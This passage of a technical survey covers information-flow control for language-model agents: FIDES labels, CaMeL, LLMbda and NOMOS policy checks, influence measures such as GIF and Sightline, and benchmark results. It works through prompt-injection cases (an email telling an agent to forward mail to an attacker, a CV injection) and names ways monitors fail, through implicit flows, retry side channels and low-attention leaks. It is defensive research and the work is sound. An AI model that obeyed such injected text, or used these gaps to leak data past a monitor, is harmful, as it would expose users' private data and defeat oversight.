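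*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turns written policies into automatic checks on tool calls. For a banking agent, one rule allowed payments only to recipients the user had named or had paid before. Together with the other checks, it cut the success rate of attacks from 46.5% to zero. The agent's success rate on harmless tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, though with only 16 tasks the drop could be due to chance. In one task, the user asked the agent to pay a bill whose account number appeared only in the bill file. An injected payment can also use an account number from a file the agent has read, so the rule refused both.

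Ray's strictest gate interfered much more with the agent's work. It reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 episodes, but it blocked 78% of calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A gate that blocked only 12% of calls allowed 30 successful attacks, which wasn't a statistically significant reduction.

A developer who can't accept these drawbacks has other options that the theorem doesn't rule out. Pandey and colleagues suggest auditing many runs offline, comparing runs while the agent works, or generating each disclosure from the authorised view alone. With the last option, the part of the assistant that writes the offer would never receive the reasons for the busy slots.

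Monitors can also use more information than one run contains. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) shows that monitoring hyperproperties without knowledge of the system's internals is infeasible in general, and adds an analysis of the program to the monitor. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (2022) distinguishes monitors that observe several runs in parallel from those that observe one session after another. A monitor of successive sessions that had recorded run A could flag the different offer in run B. But it would have had nothing to compare the first offer with, so it couldn't have stopped a leak in that offer.

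### When the block itself is visible

Blocking a call changes what the agent does next, so a developer can't predict a monitor's effect just by counting the calls it would have blocked in old logs. Ray reran the same 389 tasks with and without the strictest gate. An attack succeeded only without the gate in 34 tasks, and only with it in five. Ray attributes such cases to the agent's reaction to being blocked, though random variation between runs could account for some of them.

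Blocking an action can also leak secrets, as in Dongol's example of an error message that revealed a private setting. This problem predates language-model agents. *History-based access control and secure information flow* (2005) shows that a mechanism that grants access based on a program's past actions can itself leak confidential information.

Hiding refusals from outsiders doesn't fully prevent them from leaking information. The agent still learns of the refusal, and *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) points out that the agent can carry that information into a later call that the monitor allows.

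## Tracking labels through the agent loop and the model

Many of the rules that a monitor can enforce on a single run depend on where data came from, so the monitor needs a record of which emails, files and web pages contributed to the call it is checking. Taint tracking provides this record by carrying labels from inputs to everything the program computes from them. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft in 2025, does this for language-model agents.

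### Labels in the loop

FIDES labels every message, tool result and tool-call argument. Parts of one tool result can have different labels. For example, an email's body may be untrusted while its timestamp is trusted. The system message and the user's request normally count as trusted and public.

From there, the labels follow the agent loop:

1. When the program queries the model, the response gets the join of the labels of everything in the query.
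2. If the response is a tool call, the call and its arguments inherit that label.
3. Before the call runs, a policy engine compares its labels with the policy for that tool. If they violate the policy, FIDES blocks the call.
4. If the call runs, its result gets the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may have read.
5. The program appends the result to the conversation, and the conversation's label becomes the join of its old label and the result's.

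The policy engine is ordinary code, so an injection that takes over the model can make the model propose a harmful call but can't change the labels or the verdict.

Costa and colleagues use two basic policies. The first allows consequential calls, such as payments, only if the model made the decision in a trusted context. The second allows a call to send data out only if every recipient is permitted to read that data.

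The second policy doesn't prevent prompt injection. A stranger's text could still make the agent send a message, though only to people who are allowed to read it. The first policy on its own amounts to robust declassification, because it lets the agent release secret data if no untrusted text could have influenced the decision. The version of FIDES that Costa and colleagues tested allows a call to send email if it satisfies either policy.

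### One untrusted email

Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. One email contains an instruction to forward the top message in the mailbox to an attacker. Suppose the user, Ana, has three emails, one each from her trusted colleagues Ben and Chloe and one from a stranger. Only the sender and the recipient may read each email. The table gives the label of the whole conversation after each step.

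| Step | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ana makes her request | trusted | anyone |
| The agent reads Ben's email | trusted | Ana and Ben |
| The agent reads Chloe's email | trusted | Ana |
| The agent reads the stranger's email | untrusted | Ana |

The model's call now fails both policies whether the model obeys the stranger and tries to email the attacker or ignores the stranger and writes an honest summary for the manager. The two calls have the same labels, so the policy engine can't treat them differently.

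The label also never becomes less restrictive. If Ana later asks for a meeting room in the same conversation, FIDES blocks the booking because it is a consequential call in an untrusted context, even if the stranger's email contains no attack.

The list of readers can prevent a leak even when nobody is attacking. Microsoft's article *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to deal with his unanswered emails. One is from Priya and previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the sales but isn't allowed to know them yet. After the agent has read both, the permitted readers are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't reply to Marco without approval. It also needs approval to reply to Priya, even if the reply uses only her own email.

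### Hiding text from the main model

FIDES reduces these restrictions by keeping untrusted text out of the conversation. If part of a tool result would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name, such as `#read_emails_0`. The model can pass the name as an argument in a later tool call, and the program fills in the content just before the call runs.

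This is enough for a task such as forwarding three emails to a colleague. The model never reads the emails, so its decision to forward them stays trusted even though the emails are untrusted. A policy can then require the recipient's address to come from a trusted context and still allow untrusted text in the message.

A summary is harder, because some model has to read the emails. FIDES uses the dual-LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text. It has no tools, and its answer goes into another variable. Ana's task then takes three calls:

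1. `read_emails(number=3)` stores the emails in `#read_emails_0`.
2. `query_llm(prompt="Summarize ...", input=#read_emails_0)` stores the summary in `#query_llm_0`.
3. `send_message(to=manager, message=#query_llm_0)` sends it.

The main model chose all three calls based on Ana's request alone, so the last call satisfies the first policy. The summary may still be wrong, for instance if an instruction hidden in an email makes the quarantined model return an empty one. A stricter policy could require the message to be trusted as well, but that would rule out summarising strangers' emails. CaMeL, another 2025 system, builds on the same pattern.

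Sometimes the main model's next step depends on what a text contains. Suppose the user wants a calendar event only if one of the emails requests a meeting. FIDES has a tool that reveals a variable to the main model, but revealing a whole email makes the conversation untrusted. The alternative is to restrict the type of the quarantined model's answer, here to yes or no. The program enforces the restriction by letting the quarantined model generate only tokens that fit the type. If the answer is yes, the main model has the quarantined model extract the date and participants into a variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool.

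FIDES adds the type to the label so that policies can use it. It orders types by how much information they can carry, with yes-or-no answers lowest, then choices from a list, then free text. A policy may then allow a consequential call after the main model has seen an untrusted yes or no, because one bit cannot carry an instruction.

This is a form of endorsement, and the attacker still has some control because whoever writes the email can decide whether the answer is yes. A short answer can also carry private information, as in Dongol's Tagged Branch example, where an injection made the choice between 1 and 0 depend on the user's notes.

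### Copied secrets and secret choices

Information can leave an agent through explicit or implicit flows. In an explicit flow, the agent copies a secret or computes something from it. In an implicit flow, the secret determines which action the agent takes, or whether it acts at all. Costa and colleagues show that their label checks can enforce explicit secrecy, a property from earlier research on taint tracking that covers only explicit flows.

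To define it, take a run that starts with stored data *d₁*, and let *g* be the combined effect on the stored data of the calls in that run. Now apply the same calls to other stored data *d₂*. Explicit secrecy requires, for every such run and every *d₂*,

*d₁* ∼ *d₂* ⟹ *g*(*d₁*) ∼ *g*(*d₂*),

where ∼ means that the low data is the same. Noninterference would let the agent start again with *d₂* and choose its calls afresh. Explicit secrecy keeps the calls from the first run.

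Suppose an agent calls a tool that copies the user's calendar to a public web page. The same call with a different calendar produces a different page, so the agent violates explicit secrecy. The scheduling assistant that offered 10:00 in run A and 11:00 in run B, where the busy slot was a confidential interview, satisfies explicit secrecy. Its call in run B was "send 11:00", and that call sends 11:00 with the calendar from run A too, so the colleague sees no difference. But the assistant would not have made that call in run A. Explicit secrecy does not detect this leak because the secret affected only the choice of call. For the same reason, it does not detect leaks through the order of calls.

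The formal definition is narrower than the idea behind it. It treats the conversation as part of the program, not as stored data. If the model reads the word "interview" in the calendar and types it into an email, repeating the email call sends the same word whatever the calendar contains, so this doesn't violate the definition. FIDES's labels cover this case because the email inherits the calendar's permitted readers. The definition also assumes the model always gives the same response to the same input, and it leaves out timing and the size of network packets.

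Costa and colleagues use explicit secrecy instead of noninterference, which they consider too restrictive. Under noninterference, once any tool might have read a secret, the agent could no longer call any tool that might write something an outsider can see. The researchers regard explicit secrecy as a practical compromise that web browsers and TaintDroid, which tracks private data in smartphone apps, had already adopted.

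### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 on AgentDojo, whose 97 user tasks take place in a simulated office workspace, a travel service, a bank and a Slack team. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. Those 21 could succeed because the main model could reveal a variable and then follow the instructions in it. With policy checks, no attack succeeded against either agent.

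These counts leave out some cases that AgentDojo scores as successful attacks. In some of these, the policy had blocked the call. In others, the injected text changed only what the agent told the user, for example by making it recommend a particular place, and the policies don't try to prevent that.

The labels also suited the benchmark unusually well. Costa and colleagues marked a type of field as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it, so none of the benchmark's attacks could arrive through a field marked as trusted. Someone deploying an agent can't label fields this way because they don't know which fields future attacks will use.

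The next table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it. "Labels only" is the basic agent with labels and policy checks but no variables.

| Model and agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o, labels only | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
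| o1, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| o1, labels only | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| o1, FIDES | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

Hiding text restores some of the utility lost to the checks, except in travel, where the policy already allows many tools to run in an untrusted context. GPT-4o often confused variable names, and o1, a reasoning model, handled them better. Banking remains difficult with either model because many of its tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy forbids.

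A few successes were accidental. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transactions' descriptions, so the model used only the amounts, classified a large payment as suspicious and changed the password.

Costa and colleagues tested only part of the design. In their experiments, FIDES hid untrusted text but not secret text, and they left out the restricted answer types because most AgentDojo tasks don't need them.

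### Fewer approvals

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object to comparing FIDES with an agent that has no checks. The comparison makes FIDES look burdensome, but real agents without such checks ask a person to approve consequential actions. They therefore measure how many tasks an agent completes without any approval, and how many approvals it needs for the tasks it completes.

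The agent Prudentia builds on FIDES. Prudentia gives the main model the label of its conversation and the policy for each tool, so the model can avoid calls that FIDES would block. Before revealing a variable, the model has to explain why the content is necessary and which calls it will make afterwards.

With o3-mini on AgentDojo, the agents completed these shares of tasks without approval:

- Basic agent that asks before every consequential call: 24.3%
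- Basic agent with labels: 35.5%
- FIDES: 50.1%
- Prudentia: 59.1%

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 approvals across the whole benchmark and FIDES needed 36.8. When approvals were unlimited, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2%) than FIDES (75.7%).

Part of the saving comes from letting the user endorse a text instead of approving each call that follows from it. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten things to do. Revealing the email without endorsement makes the conversation untrusted, so the user has to approve ten calls instead of approving the email once. But if the user endorses the email and misses an injection in it, the injection can influence every later call. The experiments assume that people always reject harmful actions, which is optimistic given how rarely Claude Code's users refuse a permission prompt.

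Prudentia also stopped every attack in WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, and needed no approvals. Attacks diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the website. But WASP is an easy test for this design because its only user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, don't require the main model to read untrusted text.

### Labels in Microsoft's products

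Microsoft has added parts of this work to its products, though some of those parts are still experimental. Several of the products use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to external tools.

- GitHub's MCP server can attach labels to its results if the developer turns this on.
- GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, has an experimental setting that tracks these labels. It enforces policies only for selected GitHub tools.
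- Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, includes a module with variables, a quarantined model and policy checks.
- An open-source gateway adds labels to the results of MCP servers that don't provide their own.

The GitHub labels mark files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. An agent that has read both kinds may not post publicly. This rule stops the GitHub attack that Dongol modelled, in which a public issue contained instructions for an agent to publish private data. An agent that stays within public repositories, or within private ones, can still work freely. However, malicious text counts as trusted once somebody has copied it into a private repository.

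### When every input may affect every output

Variables help only with text that the main model doesn't have to read. Once the model has read a piece of text, FIDES applies that text's label to everything the model writes afterward, because any token in a language model's input may influence any token of its output. This is safe, but it over-taints, meaning that it also labels output that the text didn't influence.

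*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts from 2,103 families of open-source projects, in which a program fills the gaps in a template with data. Between 12% and 14% of these pieces of data had no visible effect on the model's output. Joining all the labels is therefore usually correct for a single query, but it sometimes adds unnecessary ones. In an agent, these accumulate because each output becomes part of the input to later queries.

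One response is to drop the labels of inputs that had little influence on the output. In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. One was retrieval, which places selected documents in the prompt, and the other was a *k*-nearest-neighbours language model, which bases its predictions partly on stored passages that resemble the current text. They compared both with asking a model to predict the right label. In an agent setting, their method improved on this baseline in more than 85% of cases.

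Costa and colleagues describe the procedure as finding a subset of the inputs that gives a similar response, then generating the response again from that subset alone. The second step guarantees that omitted text can't directly affect the new response, because the new query doesn't contain it. But the guarantee doesn't cover the choice of subset, which the omitted text may have affected. If a secret document determines whether the agent keeps another document, the response can reveal something about the secret without having its label.

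RTBAS (Zhong et al., 2025) also tracks labels and is meant to discard those that don't matter. It has two ways of screening the inputs to a tool call. In the first, a language model judges which inputs the call depends on. The second uses attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text when it computes each new token. A small trained network predicts whether each region of the input mattered, based on the attention that region received, weighted by how sensitive the output is to it.

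Neither method comes with a proof, so RTBAS is only as reliable as the judge or the trained network. Xu and colleagues tested the attention version on prompts that contained a unique name, number or web address. When the output repeated that value word for word, information had certainly flowed, and RTBAS detected 42% to 77% of these flows, depending on the model. They used a setting that balanced missed flows against false alarms. A more cautious setting would miss fewer flows but also remove fewer unnecessary labels.

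### Measuring influence with small changes

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer et al., 2026) defines influence mathematically. A model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The paper's method, Geometric Information Flow, measures how much the next token *Y* would reveal about a small amount of random noise *U* if the noise were added to the embeddings of one passage.

The measure is the mutual information I(*U*; *Y*), which is zero if the token doesn't depend on the noise at all. Computing it exactly would take far too long, so GIF uses an upper limit:

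I(*U*; *Y*) ≤ ½ log det(Id + τ*M*) + o(τ), with *M* = *J*ᵀ*W*ᵀ*F W J*.

Here τ is the variance of the noise and Id is the identity matrix. The matrix *J* describes how a small change to the passage moves the model's internal state, and *W* turns that state into a score for each possible next token. *F* describes how sensitive the token probabilities are to those scores. The error term o(τ) shrinks faster than τ as the noise decreases. Štorek and colleagues prove the limit and check the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

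In one GIF example, an agent screens job applicants, and a CV contains an instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the injected instruction, 27 to the system prompt and 16 to the remaining text. These bits measure how visible the added noise would be in the output, not how much of the CV the recommendation reveals.

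Štorek and colleagues tested GIF on six models with three benchmarks: AgentDojo, MSB (another prompt-injection benchmark) and AgentDAM, which tests for privacy leaks by web agents. GIF ranked input tokens by their influence on each action. Each run's score was the share of top-ranked tokens that belonged to the injected or private text. The table shows how well this score separated runs that broke the rules from runs that didn't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The RTBAS figures come from Štorek and colleagues' own version of its attention method.

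| Benchmark | GIF, top 5 tokens | RTBAS, top 5 tokens | GIF, top 50 tokens | RTBAS, top 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| MSB | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| AgentDAM | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

GIF does better throughout, but the scoring uses the known location of the injected or private text, which a deployed system wouldn't have. High influence also isn't necessarily harmful, since an honest summary depends heavily on the text it summarises. Štorek and colleagues therefore give the most influential passages to a language model that decides whether to allow the action. On AgentDojo and MSB, the small model Qwen 3 8B, given three passages per action, matched GPT-5.5 reading the full record, at less than 1/81 of the cost. The proof doesn't cover the language model's decision.

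GIF needs access to a model's internals, so Štorek and colleagues also measured influence in a small substitute model. For two larger agent models, the substitution changed a combined measure of missed violations and false alarms by at most 0.7 percentage points. But the proof covers only the model in which GIF measures influence, so using a substitute gives no guarantee about the agent's own model.

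### Little influence can still mean a complete leak

A low GIF score doesn't show that a secret is safe. The proof covers only small amounts of noise around the actual prompt, but noninterference is about replacing the secret with a completely different one.

Xu and colleagues prove this with a simple counterexample. In terms of the calendar assistant, let *u* be 1 if the busy slot is an interview and −1 if it is an ordinary meeting, and suppose the model offers 11:00 with probability

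1 / (1 + e^(−20*u*))

and 10:00 otherwise. If the slot is an interview, the model offers 11:00 with near certainty. A slightly different *u* would hardly change that probability, and the sensitivity that GIF relies on is only 8.2 × 10⁻⁷. Yet if the slot is an ordinary meeting, the model offers 10:00 with the same near certainty. The colleague can read the secret from the offer, even though its measured influence is almost zero.

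Such confidence is common. For one in five outputs, Qwen3-8B gave one token more than 99% of the probability. Xu and colleagues tested how well several methods distinguished inputs that affected the output from those that didn't. On the most confident fifth of outputs, GIF scored 0.49 to 0.65, depending on the model, on the same scale from chance to perfect. A version of GIF that summed influence over 32 tokens scored 0.63 to 0.75.

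Across all outputs, RTBAS did better than GIF in Xu and colleagues' tests, the opposite of what Štorek and colleagues found. In one study, the task was to determine whether an input affected an output at all, while in the other it was to find injected or private text in an agent's run. Xu and colleagues also trained RTBAS on their own data, which may have helped it. The two studies don't establish which method is better in general.

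Low attention doesn't rule out a leak either. A passage's content helps determine how much attention it receives, so a model can almost ignore one version of a passage but depend on another. Xu and colleagues construct a case in which a passage receives 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ of the attention, yet changing it reverses the output. They found nothing so extreme in ordinary prompts, but those prompts weren't written to evade detection. In them, every input that affected Qwen3-8B's output received at least 1% of the attention from at least 11 of the model's 1,152 attention heads, each of which weighs the earlier text separately.

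Deleting a passage to see whether the output changes has a different weakness. If the prompt contains the same secret twice, deleting one copy may change nothing, because the model can use the other.

Xu and colleagues can prove only in a limited sense that a passage has no influence on the output. In a standard transformer, information moves between positions in the text only through attention. If every later position gives a passage zero attention weight, small changes to the passage can't affect the output. In practice, almost every passage gets some weight, so this result rarely justifies removing a label.

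The tool, Sightline, therefore offers a statistical guarantee. It learns from labelled examples which attention patterns indicate that the model used an input, and it sets its threshold so that it misses at most a chosen share of real flows on average. With that share set to 1%, it removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels in projects outside its training data. In an agent with label checks, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels and let no attack past the integrity policy.

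The guarantee holds only if new queries resemble the ones that Xu and colleagues used to set the threshold, and an attacker has an incentive to write text that doesn't. They also defined real flows by having three language models vote on whether the output reflected each input. Even under ideal conditions, with a 1% miss rate, an agent that makes 100 queries, each with one real flow, would lose about one needed label on average.

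## Leaks through branches and retries, and a language that rules them out

FIDES tracks secrets that an agent copies, but not secrets that affect which call the agent makes. The model usually makes those decisions internally, where an outside program can't track them. If the model instead writes its whole plan as a program, many of the decisions become `if` statements, and the interpreter can check what each condition depends on.

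CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, works this way. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after more than two years of very little progress on prompt injection. Garby and colleagues later found that CaMeL's interpreter misses a kind of leak known since the 1970s. Their own language, LLMbda, comes with a proof that it rules out this kind of leak.

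### A program written before the data arrives

In CaMeL's version of the dual-LLM pattern, a privileged model turns the user's request into a program in restricted Python before it processes any emails or documents. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs information from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model.

Suppose Ana asks her agent to send her notes to the person Ben names in his latest email. The program might be:

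```
email = get_last_email("Ben")
address = ask_quarantined("Whose address does Ben give?", email)
send_email(to=address, body=notes)
```

An injection in the email can't add a line to this program, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the dual-LLM pattern alone protects the plan but not the values that pass through it. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it. Here `address` inherits the untrusted label of `email`. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' labels against a policy written as a Python function. According to TechSpot, the interpreter can then block the call or ask the user to confirm it.

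### A four-line leak

An interpreter can also track some implicit flows. While it runs code under a condition, it adds the condition's label to everything the code assigns. The combined label of all the conditions in force is the program-counter label, or *pc*. Outside any `if` statement or loop, *pc* is low.

However, this method labels only the assignments that run. In the following program for the calendar assistant, `interview` is secret and everything else starts low.

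```
1  offer = "11:00"; seen = False
2  if interview: seen = True
3  if not seen: offer = "10:00"
4  send(colleague, offer)
```

| Line | Run A: ordinary meeting | Run B: interview |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `offer` is 11:00 (low), `seen` is False (low) | `offer` is 11:00 (low), `seen` is False (low) |
| 2 | Nothing happens, so `seen` stays False (low) | `seen` becomes True (high) |
| 3 | `offer` becomes 10:00 (low, because `seen` is low) | Nothing happens, so `offer` stays 11:00 (low) |
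| 4 | The colleague receives 10:00 | The colleague receives 11:00 |

The label of `offer` is low in both runs, so a policy against sending secrets allows both messages. Yet the colleague can tell from the offer whether there is an interview. In run A, `seen` depends on the secret, but its label is still low because line 2 assigned nothing. *We are Family* uses the term "hidden implicit flow" for a leak through a missing update. Fenton proposed the original version of this example, and Denning used it in 1976 to show that updating labels only when an assignment runs is insecure.

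Garby and colleagues found this flaw in CaMeL's interpreter. They also found that inserting an untrusted value into a text string made the value count as trusted. CaMeL's labelling rules existed only in the Python code that implements them, which made such mistakes hard to notice.

### Stopping before the assignment

The usual remedy is the no-sensitive-upgrade rule, which *Generalizing Permissive-Upgrade in Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (2015) credits to Zdancewic. A program may assign to a variable *x* only if

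*pc* ⊑ label(*x*),

where label(*x*) is the label that *x* had before the assignment. *From Fine- to Coarse-Grained Dynamic Information Flow Control and Back* (2022) puts the reason in terms of decisions: the decision to change a variable must not depend on anything more sensitive than the variable's current label.

On line 2 of run B, *pc* is high and `seen` is low, so the interpreter stops the program. Raising the label of `seen` in run B would not prevent the leak in run A, where `seen` carries the same secret under a low label.

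Run A still finishes and offers 10:00. The colleague can no longer receive two different offers, but if no offer arrives, they may guess that there is an interview. A programmer can avoid this by labelling `seen` and `offer` high on line 1. Both runs then reach line 4, where the policy blocks both messages.

The rule also stops some harmless programs. Austin and Flanagan's *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* describes a program that sets a public variable to true, sets it to false if a secret is true, and then sets it back to true. The result is always true, but the rule stops the program whenever the secret is true. The paper's alternative marks the variable as partially leaked and lets the program continue until it branches on that variable. This accepts the harmless program and stops run B on line 3 instead of line 2.

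Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Russo and Sabelfeld, in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis*, prove that a secure monitor that sees only the code being executed must interfere with some programs that a standard analysis of the program text accepts. Their argument also works for the calendar program:

1. Delete the assignment on line 3. The program now always offers 11:00, so it leaks nothing.
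2. Restore line 3 and delete the assignment on line 2. The program now always offers 10:00, so it leaks nothing either.
3. To the monitor, run B of the original looks the same as an interview-day run of the program that always offers 11:00. Run A looks the same as an ordinary run of the program that always offers 10:00.
4. A monitor that accepts both harmless programs must therefore accept both runs of the original, which leaks.

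A monitor can avoid this limit by analyzing the branch that didn't run. Russo and Sabelfeld describe hybrid monitors that raise the label of every variable the skipped branch could have changed, so `seen` is high after line 2 in both runs. This works well for a plan that is complete before it starts. LLMbda uses the stricter rule because a model may write more code during the run.

### Retries outside the interpreter

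Without the no-sensitive-upgrade rule, a program could repeat the four-line trick for every bit of a secret and reveal all of it. With the rule, the first forbidden assignment ends the run, so an observer who sees only the final result learns at most one bit from the early stop.

If the program sends messages along the way, where they stop can reveal more. For example, a program could count upwards in public and stop when it reaches the secret number. But this takes up to 2^*n* messages for an *n*-bit secret. Russo and Sabelfeld note that an attacker who relies on such leaks can't learn a secret in time polynomial in its size. A single-bit secret can still leak quickly, since it takes at most two messages.

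Retries can weaken the limit for long secrets too. If CaMeL's program fails, the planner receives an error message and writes another program. This loop runs outside the interpreter that tracks labels, so each new program starts with clean labels even though it may depend on the error. In principle, each program could fail with one of two distinguishable errors depending on a different bit of a secret, so ten failures would carry ten bits into code that the interpreter treats as public. Untrusted text in an error message could also influence the next program, which the interpreter would still treat as trusted.

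According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's designers acknowledge this problem and censor the error messages, but this gives no formal guarantee. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports that CaMeL's own paper also demonstrates two side channels against the system, one using an indirect dependency and the other an exception that the attacker triggers. The CaMeL paper concludes that the system is vulnerable to side-channel attacks.

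### Labels on conversations

LLMbda is a small language for writing both an agent and the code that the agent's model generates. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language of functions that theorists use in proofs. Retry loops and conversations with the model are part of the program, so the interpreter tracks them too.

Every value has a label, and so does the conversation. When the program sends a value to the model, the conversation's label becomes the join of its current label and the value's. The no-sensitive-upgrade rule applies to the conversation as it does to variables. In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, a program asks the model to remember that *x* is false. If a secret is true, the program then tells the model to set *x* to true. Finally, the program asks the model for *x*. When the secret is true, LLMbda stops the run before the second message is sent, because *pc*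 is secret and the conversation is public.

Two operations control what a conversation contains:

- `fork` runs some code on a copy of the conversation and then discards the copy. The result keeps its label.
- `clear` empties the conversation, so earlier messages no longer affect its label.

A program can build a quarantined model by forking the conversation, clearing the copy, sending it the untrusted email and returning its answer. The answer is labeled untrusted, but the main conversation stays trusted.

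When the model responds with code, LLMbda runs it with *pc* set to the label of the conversation that produced it. If that conversation contained a stranger's email, everything the code computes is untrusted and the code can't change a trusted conversation, whatever an attacker gets the model to write.

Tools enforce policies by checking labels. For example, an email tool can stop the run unless the subject and body are trusted. Garby and colleagues tested this on a task where an agent reads an email about a meeting and sends its author a reminder. An injection in the email asked for a cancellation instead. An agent that kept everything in one conversation, with no such check, sent the cancellation, while one that wrote its program before reading the email sent the reminder. The quarantined model had to extract the recipient's address from the email, so the policy couldn't require the recipient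 to be trusted, and an attacker could still have changed the address.

### Comparing runs that may never finish

Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference for LLMbda. An early version of the theorem assumed a model that always gives the same response to the same conversation. The later version allows random responses and also has to account for runs that never produce a result, either because they go on forever or because the interpreter stops them.

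For a given input, let μ(*q*) be the probability that a run finishes with the visible result *q*. These probabilities add up to at most 1, and whatever is missing is the probability that the run produces no result. Two such distributions, μ and ν, are compatible if there is a third, ω, whose probabilities also add up to at most 1, such that for every *q*

μ(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) and ν(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*).

In other words, μ and ν could become the same distribution if more of their runs finished. Termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference requires that any two inputs that look the same to the observer lead to compatible distributions. "Termination-insensitive" means it does not cover leaks through whether a run finishes.

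The smallest possible ω assigns each result the larger of its two probabilities, so adding up those larger values and checking whether the sum exceeds 1 is enough to test compatibility. The table does this for four versions of the calendar assistant. Each pair gives the probabilities of offering 10:00 and 11:00, and the last column gives the total variation distance, counting only the offers.

| Ordinary meeting | Interview | Sum of larger values | Compatible | Distance |
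|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.45, 0.45) | 1 | yes | 0.05 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 1.8 | no | 0.8 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 | yes | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | 1 | yes | 0.5 |

In the top row, a tenth of the runs on interview days produce no offer, and the rest split evenly as before. The assistant with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 always finishes, so it would have to behave identically in both cases, but it doesn't. The (1, 0) and (0, 0) pair represents the four-line program under the no-sensitive-upgrade rule. The program offers 10:00 after an ordinary meeting and stops if there is an interview.

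The bottom row shows how much the definition can let an assistant leak. This assistant tosses a coin to choose a slot, then hangs if the coin chose 11:00 on an ordinary day or 10:00 on an interview day. Half of its runs produce an offer, and every offer reveals the secret. The definition permits this because the secret affects only whether a run finishes. Garby and colleagues first tried a definition that compared only the runs that finish. That definition was wrong because it would reject this assistant, whose finished runs have the distributions (1, 0) and (0, 1), even though the only leak is through hanging.

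Compatibility does limit the distance. For each result, |μ(*q*) − ν(*q*)| equals twice the larger value minus the sum of the two. The larger values add up to at most 1, so

½ Σ |μ(*q*) − ν(*q*)| ≤ ½ [(1 − Σ μ(*q*)) + (1 − Σ ν(*q*))].

The right-hand side is the average probability of producing no result. All three compatible pairs in the table reach this limit. The guarantee is weaker when runs fail more often. If every run finishes, the limit is zero and the requirement becomes ordinary probabilistic noninterference.

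The distance in the table counts only offers, but a colleague who can tell that no offer is coming learns more. For the four-line program, counting silence as an observation raises the distance from 0.5 to 1, which means the colleague can always identify the secret.

### Proving it by skipping secrets

To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues have to find a suitable ω for every program and every pair of inputs. They construct it by imagining a second way of running programs. This version works normally until a label becomes too high for the observer. It then skips that part of the computation and returns an empty value in its place. They prove three facts about it:

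- Skipping never makes a visible result less likely. The skipped part can't hang or stop the run, and under LLMbda's rules it couldn't have changed anything the observer sees.
- Skipping gives the same distribution for any two inputs that look alike to the observer, because it never uses the parts that differ.
- The resulting probabilities add up to at most 1.

Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the real distributions for two such inputs, and let ω₀ and ω₁ be the distributions with skipping. Then, for every visible result,

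μ₀ ≤ ω₀ = ω₁ ≥ μ₁.

The shared distribution is the ω that the definition requires. Smith and Alpízar had used a similar argument for simpler programs, where they could delete the secret parts from the program text in advance. That isn't possible in LLMbda, because the model writes some of the code during the run. The skipping version has 76 rules. The proof checker Lean verified the argument. It also verified that the interpreter gives each result with the probability the theory assigns to it, provided the model's responses follow the probabilities assumed in the theory.

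The theory contains no clock, so the theorem doesn't rule out a program that takes longer when a secret is true. The theorem also assumes the labels are correct, so it offers no protection against text from a source that a developer has wrongly marked as trusted. All data sources and tools in LLMbda are part of the program, so the proof doesn't cover the behaviour of real websites or external services.

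### Trusting a value without revealing it

Strict integrity labels rule out some ordinary tasks, such as the bill payment that NOMOS blocked. LLMbda permits these tasks through its `endorse` operation.

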